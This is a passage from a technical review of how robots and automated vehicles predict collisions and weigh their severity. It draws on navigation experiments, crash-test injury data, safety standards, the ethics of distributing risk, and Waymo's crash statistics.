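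Here α and β are the numbers of imaginary examples with and without a collision, and they always add up to 5. If the car could stop within the free space it can see, α is zero, so the prior probability of a collision is zero. Otherwise, α is positive. The following table uses invented numbers, with α = 4 whenever the car could not stop within that space.

| Situation | Similar examples | Of these, labelled 1 | P |
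|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop, no experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not stop, no experience | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Could not stop, experience mostly good | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Could not stop, experience often bad | 100 | 40 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the car behaves as if it had only the stopping rule. In the third, a hundred similar examples outweigh the five imaginary ones, and the car may take the corner too fast to stop. These numbers are realistic, since predictions in a familiar kind of building used the equivalent of 100 or more examples, while those in an unfamiliar environment used far less than one.

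In simulated hallways like those in the training data, the car drove about 80% faster than one that obeyed the stopping rule, and it reached the goal every time. On average it broke the rule by 5.75 metres, meaning it would have needed that much more visible free space to stop.

The researchers then tested the prior on 25 maps in which a hallway led into a forest. The car had trained only in hallways. It succeeded on all 25 maps with the prior but on only 3 without it. Without data or a prior, the predictor gave every plan in the forest a collision probability of 0.5. This added the same penalty to every plan, so the planner chose the fastest. The car with the prior slowed down, and in the forest it had no speed advantage over a rule-based car.

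A real model car trained on simulated hallways also did well, finishing a winding course through a laboratory in 11.5 seconds, against 23.7 for the stopping rule. The rule kept slowing the car to about 1 metre per second because obstacles blocked its view, whereas the learned planner took most corners at up to 3 metres per second. In another building's hallways, the car relied on its training experience, and in the open areas between them it relied on the prior. These were single runs, so they show that the method can work on a real car but not how often it fails.

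The prior is weaker than a hard rule because it only raises P, which the planner multiplies by a penalty that the engineer chooses. When this penalty was very low, the simulated car crashed in every run, even when it had the prior and no training data.

The method also relies on the four features to detect unfamiliar places. Richter and colleagues explicitly assume that two situations with the same features have the same risk of collision, whatever the building. Suppose a warehouse has corridors as wide and straight as those in the training data, but workers leave pallets just around the corners. The features would match the training data almost perfectly until a pallet came into view. The predictor would find a hundred similar examples that indicated low risk, and the prior would have little effect on the estimate. The car would then take the corner too fast, whereas the stopping rule would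 have slowed it down.

### Tall grass and bumpy ground

At a blind corner, the stopping rule makes the robot too cautious about space it can't see. A rule can also fail on visible objects. A laser scanner measures where surfaces are, so a robot that avoids everything the scanner detects will avoid tall grass as if it were a wall.

In *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a 17-kilogram four-wheeled robot learned from experience what it could drive over. It drove at random for 34 hours in an urban area and 8 hours off-road, changing its speed and direction gradually so that its movements resembled real driving. Like the model car that trained itself, it backed away from obstacles on its own and needed a person's help when it flipped over.

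Afterwards, software labelled the recordings with collisions, bumpy ground and the robot's position. It detected bumps from how fast the robot was rocking. A neural network then learned to predict all three for each step of a planned movement, given one camera image. The planner used these predictions to head for a goal while avoiding collisions and, if the user wished, rough ground.

For comparison, the researchers used a robot that drove towards the goal and avoided everything its laser scanner detected. Each robot made 25 runs in the urban area.

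| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Average bumpiness |
|---|---|---|
| BADGR | 25 of 25 | 8.7 |
| BADGR without a penalty for bumps | 25 of 25 | 15.0 |
| Laser scanner rule | 25 of 25 | 13.3 |
| Driving straight at the goal | 5 of 25 | not given |

BADGR had no advantage in reaching the goal, but it gave a smoother ride because it had learned that paved paths are smoother than grass and used them without being programmed to.

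The equal success rates are weak evidence that experience can replace the rule, because the rule helped to train the model. To avoid damaging property in the urban area, the researchers had the software record a "collision" whenever the scanner measured an obstacle close by. The network therefore learned to predict from a camera image when the scanner would detect something nearby. This is useful because a camera is cheaper than a laser scanner, but the model also misses whatever the scanner misses.

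Off-road, the scanner reacted to grass so often that the researchers could not use it for labelling. They used the robot's motion sensor instead, so the labels recorded when the robot got stuck. The rule-based robot rarely crashed, but it sometimes ended up surrounded by grass, turned in a full circle without finding a way out, and stopped. BADGR almost always reached the goal and was 1.2 times as fast on average. The rule was already good at preventing collisions, so the learned model's main advantage here was that it kept going.

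BADGR collided in every run when the researchers moved it to a new area without further training. After it trained on three more hours of data, gathered by driving itself around the new area, it succeeded in every run. A model trained on those three hours alone failed in most runs. In the first runs, before this extra training, BADGR had no equivalent of the stopping rule. Kahn and colleagues suggest that a robot that is cautious in new places would need less human help while it gathers data.

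An engineer can predict that the scanner rule will stop the robot in front of tall grass, but would find it much harder to predict from the network's weights that BADGR would crash in the new area. BADGR did reach its goals in three other unfamiliar places, but all the tests took place where nothing else moved.

### Warning signs outside the navigation software

Some newer robots follow written directions, such as "go down the hall and stop by the kitchen table", using a large neural network that turns camera images and text into movements. They don't have a separate collision predictor, but if the network has learned to avoid walls, its scores for the possible movements might indicate when a collision is likely.

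In October 2026, Pham, Luong and Le tested six published systems in simulated homes for *Successful but Unsafe*. In most tests of this kind, the simulator lets a robot that drives into a wall slide along it. With sliding, between 39% and 57% of each system's runs that counted as successful included at least one collision, and the system that reached the most goals had the highest share of these runs. When the researchers turned sliding off, so that a blocked robot stayed where it was, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

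The researchers then compared three possible warning signs of a collision within the next three steps. The first was the system's own scores, including how evenly they were spread over the options. The second was the clearance ahead, calculated from depth images. The third was movement history, which gives a warning if the robot has already tried and failed to move forward from the same position while facing the same direction.

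The next table shows how often each sign ranked a random dangerous moment above a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover the six systems on the main set of tests.

| Warning sign | All decisions | Where the robot had not yet been blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own scores | 0.30–0.67 | 0.48–0.65 |
| Clearance from depth images | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Movement history | 0.86–0.98 | no warning possible |

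Movement history did best overall because these robots often pushed against the same wall repeatedly. For one system, all 28,428 warnings it gave preceded a collision. But it can't warn of a first contact, so a robot that relied on it would have to hit each obstacle once, which might be acceptable for furniture but not for a small child. Only the depth images gave useful warning of first contacts, and they missed boundaries that had no visible surface.

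These results don't show that rules beat trained collision predictors, because nobody had trained the six systems to output a collision probability. Their scores were a by-product of choosing a route. Pham and colleagues add that information about collisions might still exist deeper inside the networks. The results do show that an engineer should not assume that a robot's confidence in a movement reflects how safe the movement is.

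The researchers built a simple guard from the two better signs. It blocks a forward step if the clearance would fall below 5 centimetres or if the same step has failed before. Then it turns the robot to the nearest clear direction, moves it forward one step and returns control to the original system. With sliding off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the steps that ended in contact and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points in five systems. The stopping rule in the MIT experiments added time, but this guard improved both safety and success because the robots had no working collision avoidance to begin with, and a robot stuck against a wall makes no progress.

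In one system, the guard's rule about repeated steps produced all of the gain in success but left the share of successful runs without a collision at 29%. The guard's clearance rule raised that share to 39%. A perfect predictor in the same guard would have raised it to 61%, so a learned model that anticipated first contacts could still help substantially.

The guard is easy to read and test, but it is not claimed to guarantee safety. It is designed to let some doubtful steps through so that the robot does not get trapped, and it has not been tested on a physical robot.

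### A rule with learned thresholds

A rule such as "keep 5 centimetres away from everything" leaves open why the distance should be 5 centimetres and not 50. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, kept the form of a written rule but took the numbers from data. Their safety shield, published in July 2026, checks a robot's movements against a formula with 17 conditions that must hold at all times. Some of them are:

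- The robot's speed is at most 2.6 metres per second.
- Nothing is closer than 0.48 metres.
- If fewer than three people are around, nothing is closer than 0.6 metres.
- At the current speed, the robot would not hit anything within the next 0.45 seconds.

The thresholds come from recordings of people steering robots among pedestrians by remote control. These recordings contain only acceptable driving, so they don't show where acceptable driving ends. The researchers therefore made distorted copies, for example with the robot going too fast or crowding someone. A search program then tried many formulas and ranked them higher if the real recordings satisfied them and the distorted copies violated them. Changing the size of the distortions by a factor of 16 shifted the thresholds by a median of less than 1%, which suggests that the thresholds come from the recordings rather than the distortions.

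While the robot is working, the shield predicts the next five steps for each of four actions: stop, go forward, turn left and turn right. It assumes that people will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. If the robot's chosen action would violate the formula and something would come within a metre, the shield replaces it with the action that satisfies the formula by the widest margin.

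The researchers tested the shield on two navigation systems in simulated buildings with moving people, with 1,839 runs per condition. They separated contacts in which the robot drove forward into someone ahead, which it could have avoided by stopping, from those in which a person's path crossed the robot's from the side or behind.

| | Contacts without shield | Contacts with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
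| First system, person in front | 241 | 44 | 82% |
| First system, crossing paths | 455 | 297 | 35% |
| Second system, person in front | 209 | 14 | 93% |
| Second system, crossing paths | 344 | 81 | 76% |

The shield prevented many contacts, but the share of runs that reached the goal without touching anybody hardly changed. In the first system, 87% of the remaining contacts came from crossing paths. This is expected from the shield's design, since five steps may be too few to react to a person coming from the side, and people don't always walk in straight lines.

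Two features of the simulation make the results look better than they might be on a real robot. The shield received every person's exact position from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate it. The simulator also recorded a contact only if the robot tried to move and somebody was in the way. A person walking into a stopped robot did not count, so the robot could always avoid a recorded contact by stopping.

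Nukapotula and colleagues also did not test their formula against a simple rule such as stopping whenever somebody is within a metre. Their results raise doubts about how much the 17 conditions add. In the simulator, the formula recognised 52% of actual contacts and gave a warning in 22% of the periods without contact. On a physical robot, the researchers used a 1-metre distance limit instead of the formula. It triggered 28 times in six runs through an office, and the robot never came closer than 0.975 metres to anyone.

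The advantage of the formula is that an engineer can read it and look for gaps. Suppose a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared is driving towards a wall at 2.4 metres per second. It needs 1.44 metres to stop, but the formula still permits this speed at 1.1 metres from the wall, because the collision is more than 0.45 seconds away. An engineer who notices this can add a stopping-distance condition in one line. A similar gap in a neural network's predictions would be much harder to find and repair.

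### Navigation competitions

Researchers who compare their own method with a rule may put less effort into the rule. A competition avoids this problem because each team tries to make its own approach win.

In the annual Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, teams program identical wheeled robots to cross dense fields of obstacles. Each robot has a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The teams first compete in simulation, and the best are invited to run real robots between cardboard boxes with only a few centimetres to spare.

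Learned systems have tended to do better in simulation than on the physical courses built from boxes. In the contest's first year, a fully learned system had the best results in simulation, but a traditional planner won the final, according to *Jackal UGV Shines in ICRA 2022 Autonomous Navigation Challenge* (2022) from Clearpath Robotics, which makes the robot and sponsors the contest. The planner's team could adjust a few settings on site to suit the physical courses. Two years later, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) noted that the field had taken up new machine learning approaches.

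Xiao, Xu and colleagues report that no team in the final of the June 2026 contest used machine learning, for the second year in a row. The winner, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, steered towards gaps in the scanner data and set its speed with hand-written rules. Another rule stopped the robot and turned it if anything entered a zone in front of it. The zone grew with the robot's speed.

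For these traditional systems too, simulation results were a poor predictor of performance in the final. A simulated run scores zero if the robot hits anything and at most 0.5 if it reaches the goal quickly. The 2026 winner averaged 0.4975 in simulation but succeeded in only 7 of its 18 attempts in the final. Its official result was 7 successes out of 9, because the organisers counted only the best three attempts on each course. The four finalists together succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts. In 2025, the winner of the final had placed seventh in simulation.

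The contest results do not show that learned predictors are ineffective. Only four teams reached each of the last two finals, and teams choose methods that they can get running on an unfamiliar robot in a few minutes. The contest also suits hand-written rules because its obstacles are cardboard boxes, which are solid, visible to the scanner and, in 2026, stationary. The robot does not have to judge whether it can drive through an obstacle, as it would with tall grass.

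Learned systems continue to improve on the same simulated courses. *CeDR-Nav* (October 2026) reports 86% successful runs and 3% collisions on the 300 public maps, compared with 84% and 7% for an earlier learned system. Its average score was 0.43. Seven teams in the 2026 contest scored higher, although on a different set of 50 maps.

### Missing impact speeds in the comparisons

None of these comparisons includes the robot's speed at impact. The 2014 results allow a rough estimate if we assume that every failure was a collision and that each car crashed at its average speed for that map. The learned planner would have crashed three times at about 2.4 metres per second, and the stopping rule twice at 1.5 and four times at 1.3. That is half as many crashes for the learned planner, but about 50% more total impact energy. The actual impact speeds may have been quite different.

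Both MIT planners used a fixed collision penalty, so they could not rank impacts by speed. The 2015 study also assumed that the robot could recover from any collision and continue to the goal. This may be true of a model car in a corridor, but not of a heavier vehicle or the person it hits. BADGR's planner also gave every predicted collision the same, worst possible value. The robot's motion sensor measured how rough the ground was, and could probably also have measured how hard the robot hit things.

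Pham and colleagues state that contacts in their simulator have no force, speed or damage attached to them. Their results also depend on whether one counts steps that end in contact or separate collisions. In one system, the guard cut the steps that ended in contact from 18.1 to 3.2 per run, but the number of separate collisions stayed at about 2.6. In another, separate collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.3 because the robot touched a wall briefly several times where it had previously pushed against it for a long time.

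Only the 2025 BARN final graded collisions. Xiao and colleagues report that a run failed if the robot moved a box, but not if it only grazed one. The winner grazed boxes several times and would have had fewer successes under a stricter rule. Whether a box moves is a crude measure of harm, because a robot can push a light box aside at walking pace without damaging anything, or scrape past a heavy one at full speed without moving it. Safety standards for robots that work near people limit force and speed instead, but nobody reported the measurements needed to apply those standards to these experiments.

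## Measuring how harmful a collision is

A 60-kilogram delivery robot carries 67.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second, but only 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. If harm were proportional to the robot's kinetic energy, slowing to a third of the speed would reduce the harm by eight ninths. The speed-squared penalty relies on this assumption, and a slower impact usually does less harm. But the same robot at the same speed can injure one person much more than another, and a push too weak to leave a bruise can still knock somebody over.

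### What kinetic energy leaves out

When the robot hits a person who is free to move, it pushes them along and keeps some of its own speed, so only part of its energy goes into the impact. The most energy that can go into deforming the robot and the person's body is

E = ½ × (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) × u²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the robot and the person, and u is the speed at which they approach each other. The table applies this formula to the 60-kilogram robot driving at 1.5 metres per second.

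| Person | Energy of the impact |
|---|---|
| Child of 15 kg, standing free | 13.5 J |
| Same child, walking towards the robot at 1.1 m/s | 40.6 J |
| Same child, standing with their back to a wall | up to 67.5 J |
| Adult of 81.5 kg, standing free | 38.9 J |

The robot's kinetic energy is 67.5 joules in every row, but the wall makes the impact up to five times as energetic because the child cannot move away. A robot whose motor keeps running can also continue pressing after the impact. It could crush a hand against a door frame while barely moving, when its kinetic energy is close to zero.

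Even impact energy predicts injury poorly. The standing adult receives almost three times as much energy as the standing child, but the child is in more danger because a low bumper that hits an adult's shin may hit a child's chest or head.

Harm also depends on contact area, because a corner concentrates energy that a flat panel would spread out. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* report on contact with moving machine parts sets a limit of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest kind of brief impact. The 13.5 joules in the first row would have to spread over at least 75 square centimetres, a patch of about 7.5 by 10 centimetres, to stay within that limit.

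### Crash tests with an adult and a child dummy

*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) measured several of these effects by driving a robot into crash-test dummies. The robot, Qolo, is a mobility device for people with impaired legs. It weighed 60 kilograms empty, about as much as a delivery robot, and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger. The 15-kilogram child dummy represented a child aged three to five, and the adult dummy represented an average man.

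A rail system kept the robot at a constant speed, without braking, and the robot struck the dummies with a flat nylon plate. The top speed of 3.1 metres per second represents a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second meeting a person walking towards it at 1.6.

The researchers rated injuries on the abbreviated injury scale, on which level 2 is moderate and level 3 is serious. They estimated the probability of an injury from these measurements:

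- The head injury criterion (HIC) combines how violently the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. It is the duration in seconds times the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, to the power 2.5. The analyst uses whichever stretch of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest value. For example, an average of 50 g over 10 milliseconds gives 177.
- Chest deflection is how far the impact presses in the ribs, in millimetres.
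- Neck tension is the force that stretches the neck as the head bends back.
- The tibia index combines the bending and compression of the shin bone, and the researchers converted it into a probability of fracture.

The next table gives results for the 133-kilogram robot.

| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head: HIC | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's chest: probability of serious injury | not significant | not significant | 50.8% |
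| Adult's lower leg: probability of a broken shin | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

The HIC of 549 corresponds to a 14% probability of serious head injury, and the neck tension in the fastest tests corresponds to about a 20% probability of serious neck injury. Car-safety assessors regard a 5% probability as acceptable and 20% as too high.

These results suggest that no single power of speed describes harm to every part of the body. From 1.0 to 3.1 metres per second, the square of speed rises 9.6-fold. The HIC for a child's head rose 55-fold, while the probability of breaking an adult's shin rose only 4.3-fold. If an engineer chose λ to suit either body part at walking pace, the penalty at 3.1 metres per second would therefore be far too small for the head or too large for the shin. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the HIC measures acceleration rather than probability, and each ratio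 comes from only a handful of tests.

Extra mass mattered much less than extra speed. At 3.1 metres per second, the loaded robot had 2.2 times the kinetic energy of the empty one, but the peak force on the child's chest was almost the same, at 1.27 and 1.26 kilonewtons. The chest deflection was 27.6 millimetres with the loaded robot and 23.4 with the empty one, which the researchers converted into probabilities of 50.8% and 32.4%. The difference in force is so small because, according to the formula for impact energy, more than doubling the robot's mass adds just 12% when the person weighs only 15 kilograms. In a simulation that Paez-Granados and Billard fitted to their head impacts, adding mass to a robot of more than 20 kilograms made hardly any difference to head injuries.

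In the same simulation, replacing the robot's hard plastic surface with a rubber-like material lowered the HIC by up to 93%. A planner that bases its collision penalty only on mass and speed would give the hard and soft robots the same penalty.

In the simulation, a child had a 5% probability of a skull fracture at a relative speed of 1.41 metres per second. Relative speed includes the child's own movement, so if a small child walks towards the robot at 1.1 metres per second, the robot must have slowed to about 0.3 metres per second when they collide to keep the probability at 5%.

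The percentages for children are rough estimates. Injury data on children are scarce, so the researchers scaled adult injury curves to a child's body and used cautious values where they had a choice. The child dummy also could not show damage to the heart or lungs, which can happen without a broken rib.

### Falls after a light push

The dummies' falls were often more dangerous than the impact with the robot. In the child tests, 7 of 14 falls onto the concrete floor would have caused a serious head injury, as would one of the three adult falls. This risk did not clearly depend on the robot's speed. When the dummy folded up and its shoulders reached the ground before its head, the fall caused no serious head injury.

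A dummy cannot step back or put out its hands, so the tests measure how bad a fall can be but not how often a push would cause one. Paez-Granados and Billard expect a healthy young person to regain their balance more often than an older person, especially if they see the robot coming.

Falls weaken the argument for accepting more frequent but gentler collisions. If a fall does about the same harm whatever the speed of the push, part of the collision cost should not shrink when the robot slows down. The planner could then use

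collision cost = P × (c + λ × v²)

where c covers harm that does not depend on speed. Chae and colleagues used a penalty of this shape for their simulated car. In the earlier example, the planner preferred a 50% chance of a collision at 0.5 metres per second to a 20% chance at 1.5. With c above about 6.8, it would choose the faster plan, because every avoided contact is also an avoided chance of a fall. This choice might suit a ward of frail patients, although the best answer there is a third plan that is both slow and unlikely to touch anyone.

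### Limits in robot safety standards

The best-known contact limits apply to robots in factories. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, says the new edition includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. These rules limit both force and pressure, and they distinguish a trapped body part from one that can move away.

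*Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes where such limits come from. DGUV's research institute searched the literature for injury data, and a joint project with the University of Mainz mapped the force and pressure at which a small plunger pressed against the body begins to hurt. The resulting limits are much stricter than one set at a 5% chance of serious injury, since most painful contacts do no lasting damage.

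| Standard | Status | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | 2025 editions published | industrial robots and their workplaces | service robots and places open to the public |
| ISO/TS 15066 | 2016 edition still listed as current | industrial robots working alongside people | non-industrial robots |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published, revision at final draft in June 2026 | personal care robots, widened to service robots in the revision | in the 2024 draft: industrial and flying robots, robots faster than 20 km/h |

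The first two rows may not overlap for long. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* project listing gives June 2025 as the start of work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066, devoted to injury thresholds and data.

Limits set for factory robots do not automatically apply to a robot that drives among pedestrians. Even for factories, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards created by the movement of a mobile base carrying an industrial arm. Its limits therefore suit a slow arm touching a worker's shoulder better than a delivery robot hitting a child.

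ISO 13482 covers robots more like those in most navigation experiments, but ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed. The revision by ISO (2024) has clauses on collisions, on robots that tip over in a collision, and on speed and force control, with an example of how to test braking distance. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic and leaves automated cargo carriers to another standard. It also does not cover the drones that learned to avoid walls.

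The draft standard uses 20 km/h to define which robots it covers, not as a safe speed near people. That is 5.6 metres per second, nearly twice the top speed in the crash tests. Legal limits can be much lower. Paez-Granados and Billard give 6 km/h, or about 1.6 metres per second, as the limit for powered wheelchairs and similar devices in most of Europe and Japan.

Engineers can use a limit on force or pressure to decide which contacts are acceptable, but a planner choosing between two plans that both exceed the limit needs a graded measure of severity. The limit cannot rank those plans, just as a hard limit on collision probability cannot rank plans that all lead into the wall.

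### Severity in a vehicle's plan

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity. An automated car knows its own position and speed but is unsure about another vehicle's position (x and y), heading (θ) and speed (v₂). The risk at a given moment is

R = ∫ s(θ, v₁, v₂) × p(x, y, θ, v₂) dx dy dθ dv₂

The integral runs over every position and heading at which the two vehicles would overlap, and over the other vehicle's possible speeds at impact. The function p gives the probability density of each combination, s is the severity of the resulting collision, and v₁ is the car's own speed. If s were always 1, R would be the probability of a collision.

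One way to estimate R is to draw thousands of random positions, headings and speeds and average the severity over all draws, counting draws without a collision as zero. This takes a lot of computation, and a planner has to repeat it for every moment of every candidate plan.

Tolksdorf and colleagues avoid most of the computation by covering each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. For any position of the other vehicle, they can then calculate exactly which headings make two circles touch. They assume bell-shaped uncertainties and a severity that depends on the squares of the speeds, so the integrals over heading and speed have exact formulas. The computer then integrates numerically over only two variables, x and y, instead of four. With three circles per vehicle, one estimate took 0.430 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 0.422 for the collision probability alone. Including severity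 therefore adds almost no time, after a few seconds of preparation for each pair of vehicle shapes.

The circles also show where the vehicles touch. In the example, the researchers gave a weight of 20 to an impact between one car's front and the other's middle, 5 to an impact between two fronts and 1 to all others. They then simulated a car driving at 50 km/h into the side of a stationary one.

| Where the moving car hits | Highest risk value |
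|---|---|
| Front of the stationary car | 107,000 |
| Driver's door | 121,000 |
| Rear | 69,000 |

The hit on the door ranks worst, as intended. The results differ much less than the weights do, probably because the researchers made the position and heading so uncertain that a car aimed at the door might well hit the front. The example shows that the method can distinguish impact points, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous a hit on the door is, because the researchers chose the weights by hand.

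The severity formula needs correcting before anyone uses it on a road. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts them for a rear-end collision. For cars driving at 15 and 5 metres per second, this gives 250 for the head-on case and 200 for the rear-end case, before any weights. The square of the relative speed is 400 in the head-on case and 100 in the rear-end case, so the head-on impact is four times as energetic, not 1.25 times as the formula implies. An engineer could substitute the relative speed and still integrate exactly over the other car's speed.

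### Whose harm the planner counts

A collision between a car and a cyclist is a minor event for the driver and possibly a fatal one for the cyclist. The two may also differ in how well they can foresee it, for example when the car is in the cyclist's blind spot. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, therefore calculated risk separately for the automated car and for everyone around it. They compared three planners, each of which also tried to make progress along its route:

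- The egoistic planner minimised the risk to the automated car.
- The altruistic planner minimised the risk to other road users.
- The collective planner minimised the average of these two costs.

At a T-junction, the automated car had to turn left while other cars approached. With the egoistic planner, it turned before an approaching car reached the junction, while with the other two it stopped and let that car pass. The road, the traffic and the method of predicting the traffic were the same for all three, so the difference in behaviour came from whose risk each planner counted.

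Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, but raised the automated car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk. It exposed the automated car to much more danger and often protected the others little better than the collective planner did.

These percentages refer to the cost function that the planners minimised, not to crashes or injuries. The other cars followed fixed paths whatever the automated car did, although a real driver might brake for a car that turns in front of them. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the automated car's next move, and this setting affected its plans. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its moves well, but waited for a larger gap when they could not.

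### Ranking harm to different people

The collective planner comes close to minimising total expected harm, because it adds everyone's risk with equal weight. The argument for equal weights is that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it. If people had to choose a rule for all vehicles without knowing whether they would be passengers, cyclists or pedestrians, each would have the lowest expected harm under the rule that minimises the total. This rule also protects fragile people without a special provision, because hitting them does more harm.

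One objection to minimizing total risk is that it can distribute the risk unfairly. Suppose one plan exposes a single pedestrian to a 4% risk of injury, and another exposes five pedestrians to 1% each. The totals are 4% and 5%, so a planner that minimizes the total chooses the first plan and puts all the risk on one person. If a delivery robot repeats its route every day, that person may be the same resident each time.

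Injury data can make the unfairness systematic. Paez-Granados and Billard cite a 1.68 times higher risk of a broken shin for women under 40 than for men of the same age. If a robot used this figure and had to hit either a man or a woman of that age at the same speed, it would always hit the man because his bones are stronger.

An engineer can answer part of this objection by capping the risk to any one person and minimising the total risk only among plans within the cap. With a cap of 2%, the robot would choose the plan that exposes five people to 1% each. Someone still has to justify the cap, and in an emergency every plan may exceed it.

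How a robot uses personal characteristics needs a separate restriction. Paez-Granados and Billard recommend that automated vehicles recognise people by age or gender, within privacy rules, so that the controller can account for those most at risk. It seems reasonable for a robot to slow down whenever it sees a small child, but using the same information to decide which of two people to hit is much harder to defend. Engineers could let the robot use age or gender to set its speed but not to choose whom to endanger. The robot would then sometimes hit the person who suffers the worse injury.

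Another objection is that minimising total injury ignores who is responsible for the danger. Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light into the path of an automated car, which can avoid them only by swerving towards a pedestrian waiting on the pavement. If the pedestrian's expected injury is slightly smaller than the cyclist's, the car would swerve. Many people would say that the pedestrian, who did nothing to create the danger, has a stronger claim to protection. Helmets raise a similar problem, since a planner that counts only injuries would prefer to hit a cyclist who wears one over a cyclist who doesn't.

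Defenders of using total harm reply that a car has only a fraction of a second to act and cannot establish fault. The cyclist may be a child, or may have swerved around a dog. Even if the cyclist was careless, a serious injury is out of proportion to the mistake. These are good reasons not to give a careless person's safety less weight, but they do not justify moving the danger to a bystander. A limit on how much extra risk the car may impose on uninvolved people would protect the pedestrian without requiring the car to judge the cyclist.

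Responsibility is easier to assign between the vehicle and everyone else. The operator chose to put the robot on the street and benefits from the trip, so it is reasonable for the operator to accept somewhat more risk than the people the robot passes. For a delivery robot without passengers, the risk to the vehicle is only the cost of repairs, which an engineer has no reason to weigh as heavily as an injury.

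Such principles are difficult to combine in one planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues discuss an earlier planner that distributed risk according to four ethical principles. Critics responded that it used some of the principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. They conflict in the fairness example, where no plan minimises both the total risk and the highest risk to any one person.

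The dispute matters less when the robot can slow down early, which usually lowers the risk to everyone ahead of it. But even in the T-junction case, which was an ordinary left turn rather than an emergency, the choice of cost function determined who bore more of the risk.

### What a collision predictor would have to output

A probability of collision is not enough to calculate any of these measures. For each planned sequence of actions, a predictor would also have to estimate:

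- what the robot would hit, and whether it is a person
- the relative speed at impact, after any braking
- which part of the robot would touch which part of the body
- whether the person has room to move away
- how likely the person is to fall

The planner could then multiply the probability of each outcome by its harm and add up the results. If it distributes risk between people, it needs a separate total for each person.

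The predictor has to return a range of possible impact speeds and their probabilities, because an average can hide the worst cases. Suppose a plan leads to an impact at either 1.0 or 3.1 metres per second with equal probability. The crash tests at these speeds gave HIC values of 10 and 549, so the expected HIC is about 280. A curve fitted to the same tests gives only about 120 at the average speed of 2.05 metres per second.

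The planner would need to allow for model uncertainty in a collision's severity as well as its probability. The models in an ensemble might all predict a collision but differ on whether the robot would hit a curtain or a person. The planner could then assume one of the more harmful possibilities.

A robot can collect some of the training data itself by recording its speed and deceleration whenever it bumps into a box. Most of the experiments collected this information but did not use it as a label. Weighting the training examples by severity, as Ferzana did, does not replace these labels, because the model still returns only one score. A robot also can't learn about injuries by hitting people, so engineers would have to train the model to predict the physical details of an impact, then use crash-test results to convert them into injury risk.

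The probability of a fall is the hardest of these outputs to learn. Boxes provide no data on it, and Paez-Granados and Billard acknowledge that neither their dummies nor their simulation reproduces how people try to keep their balance.

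## Records of collisions involving deployed vehicles and robots

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. US rules require the company to report any contact that causes an injury or even slight property damage. These reports cover far more driving than any experiment with a model car, and the taxis encounter children, cyclists and drunk drivers, who are absent from laboratory courses.

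### Crash rates for driverless taxis

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
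| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's percentages imply 183 injury crashes, 80 airbag crashes and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. The intervals here are approximate because they include only chance variation in those three counts, not uncertainty in the human rates.

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. The company has since applied the method to newer data. Anyone can check the crash counts against the regulator's published reports.

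The human rates are harder to estimate. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, but could not adjust them for time of day.

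Waymo compares its vehicles' crash rate with the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would have a lower crash rate, but Waymo cannot calculate that rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Fewer crashes or milder ones

A lower rate of serious injuries could mean that the taxis crash less often, that their crashes are milder, or both. Looking only at crashes in which somebody was hurt can help separate these explanations. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. This suggests that Waymo's crashes are milder, although its figure is based on only three events.

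For every 100 injury crashes, Waymo had 44 crashes in which an airbag deployed, and human drivers had 43. If people fail to report some of their airbag crashes, the true human figure is higher, but Waymo did not correct for this because no estimate of the underreporting exists.

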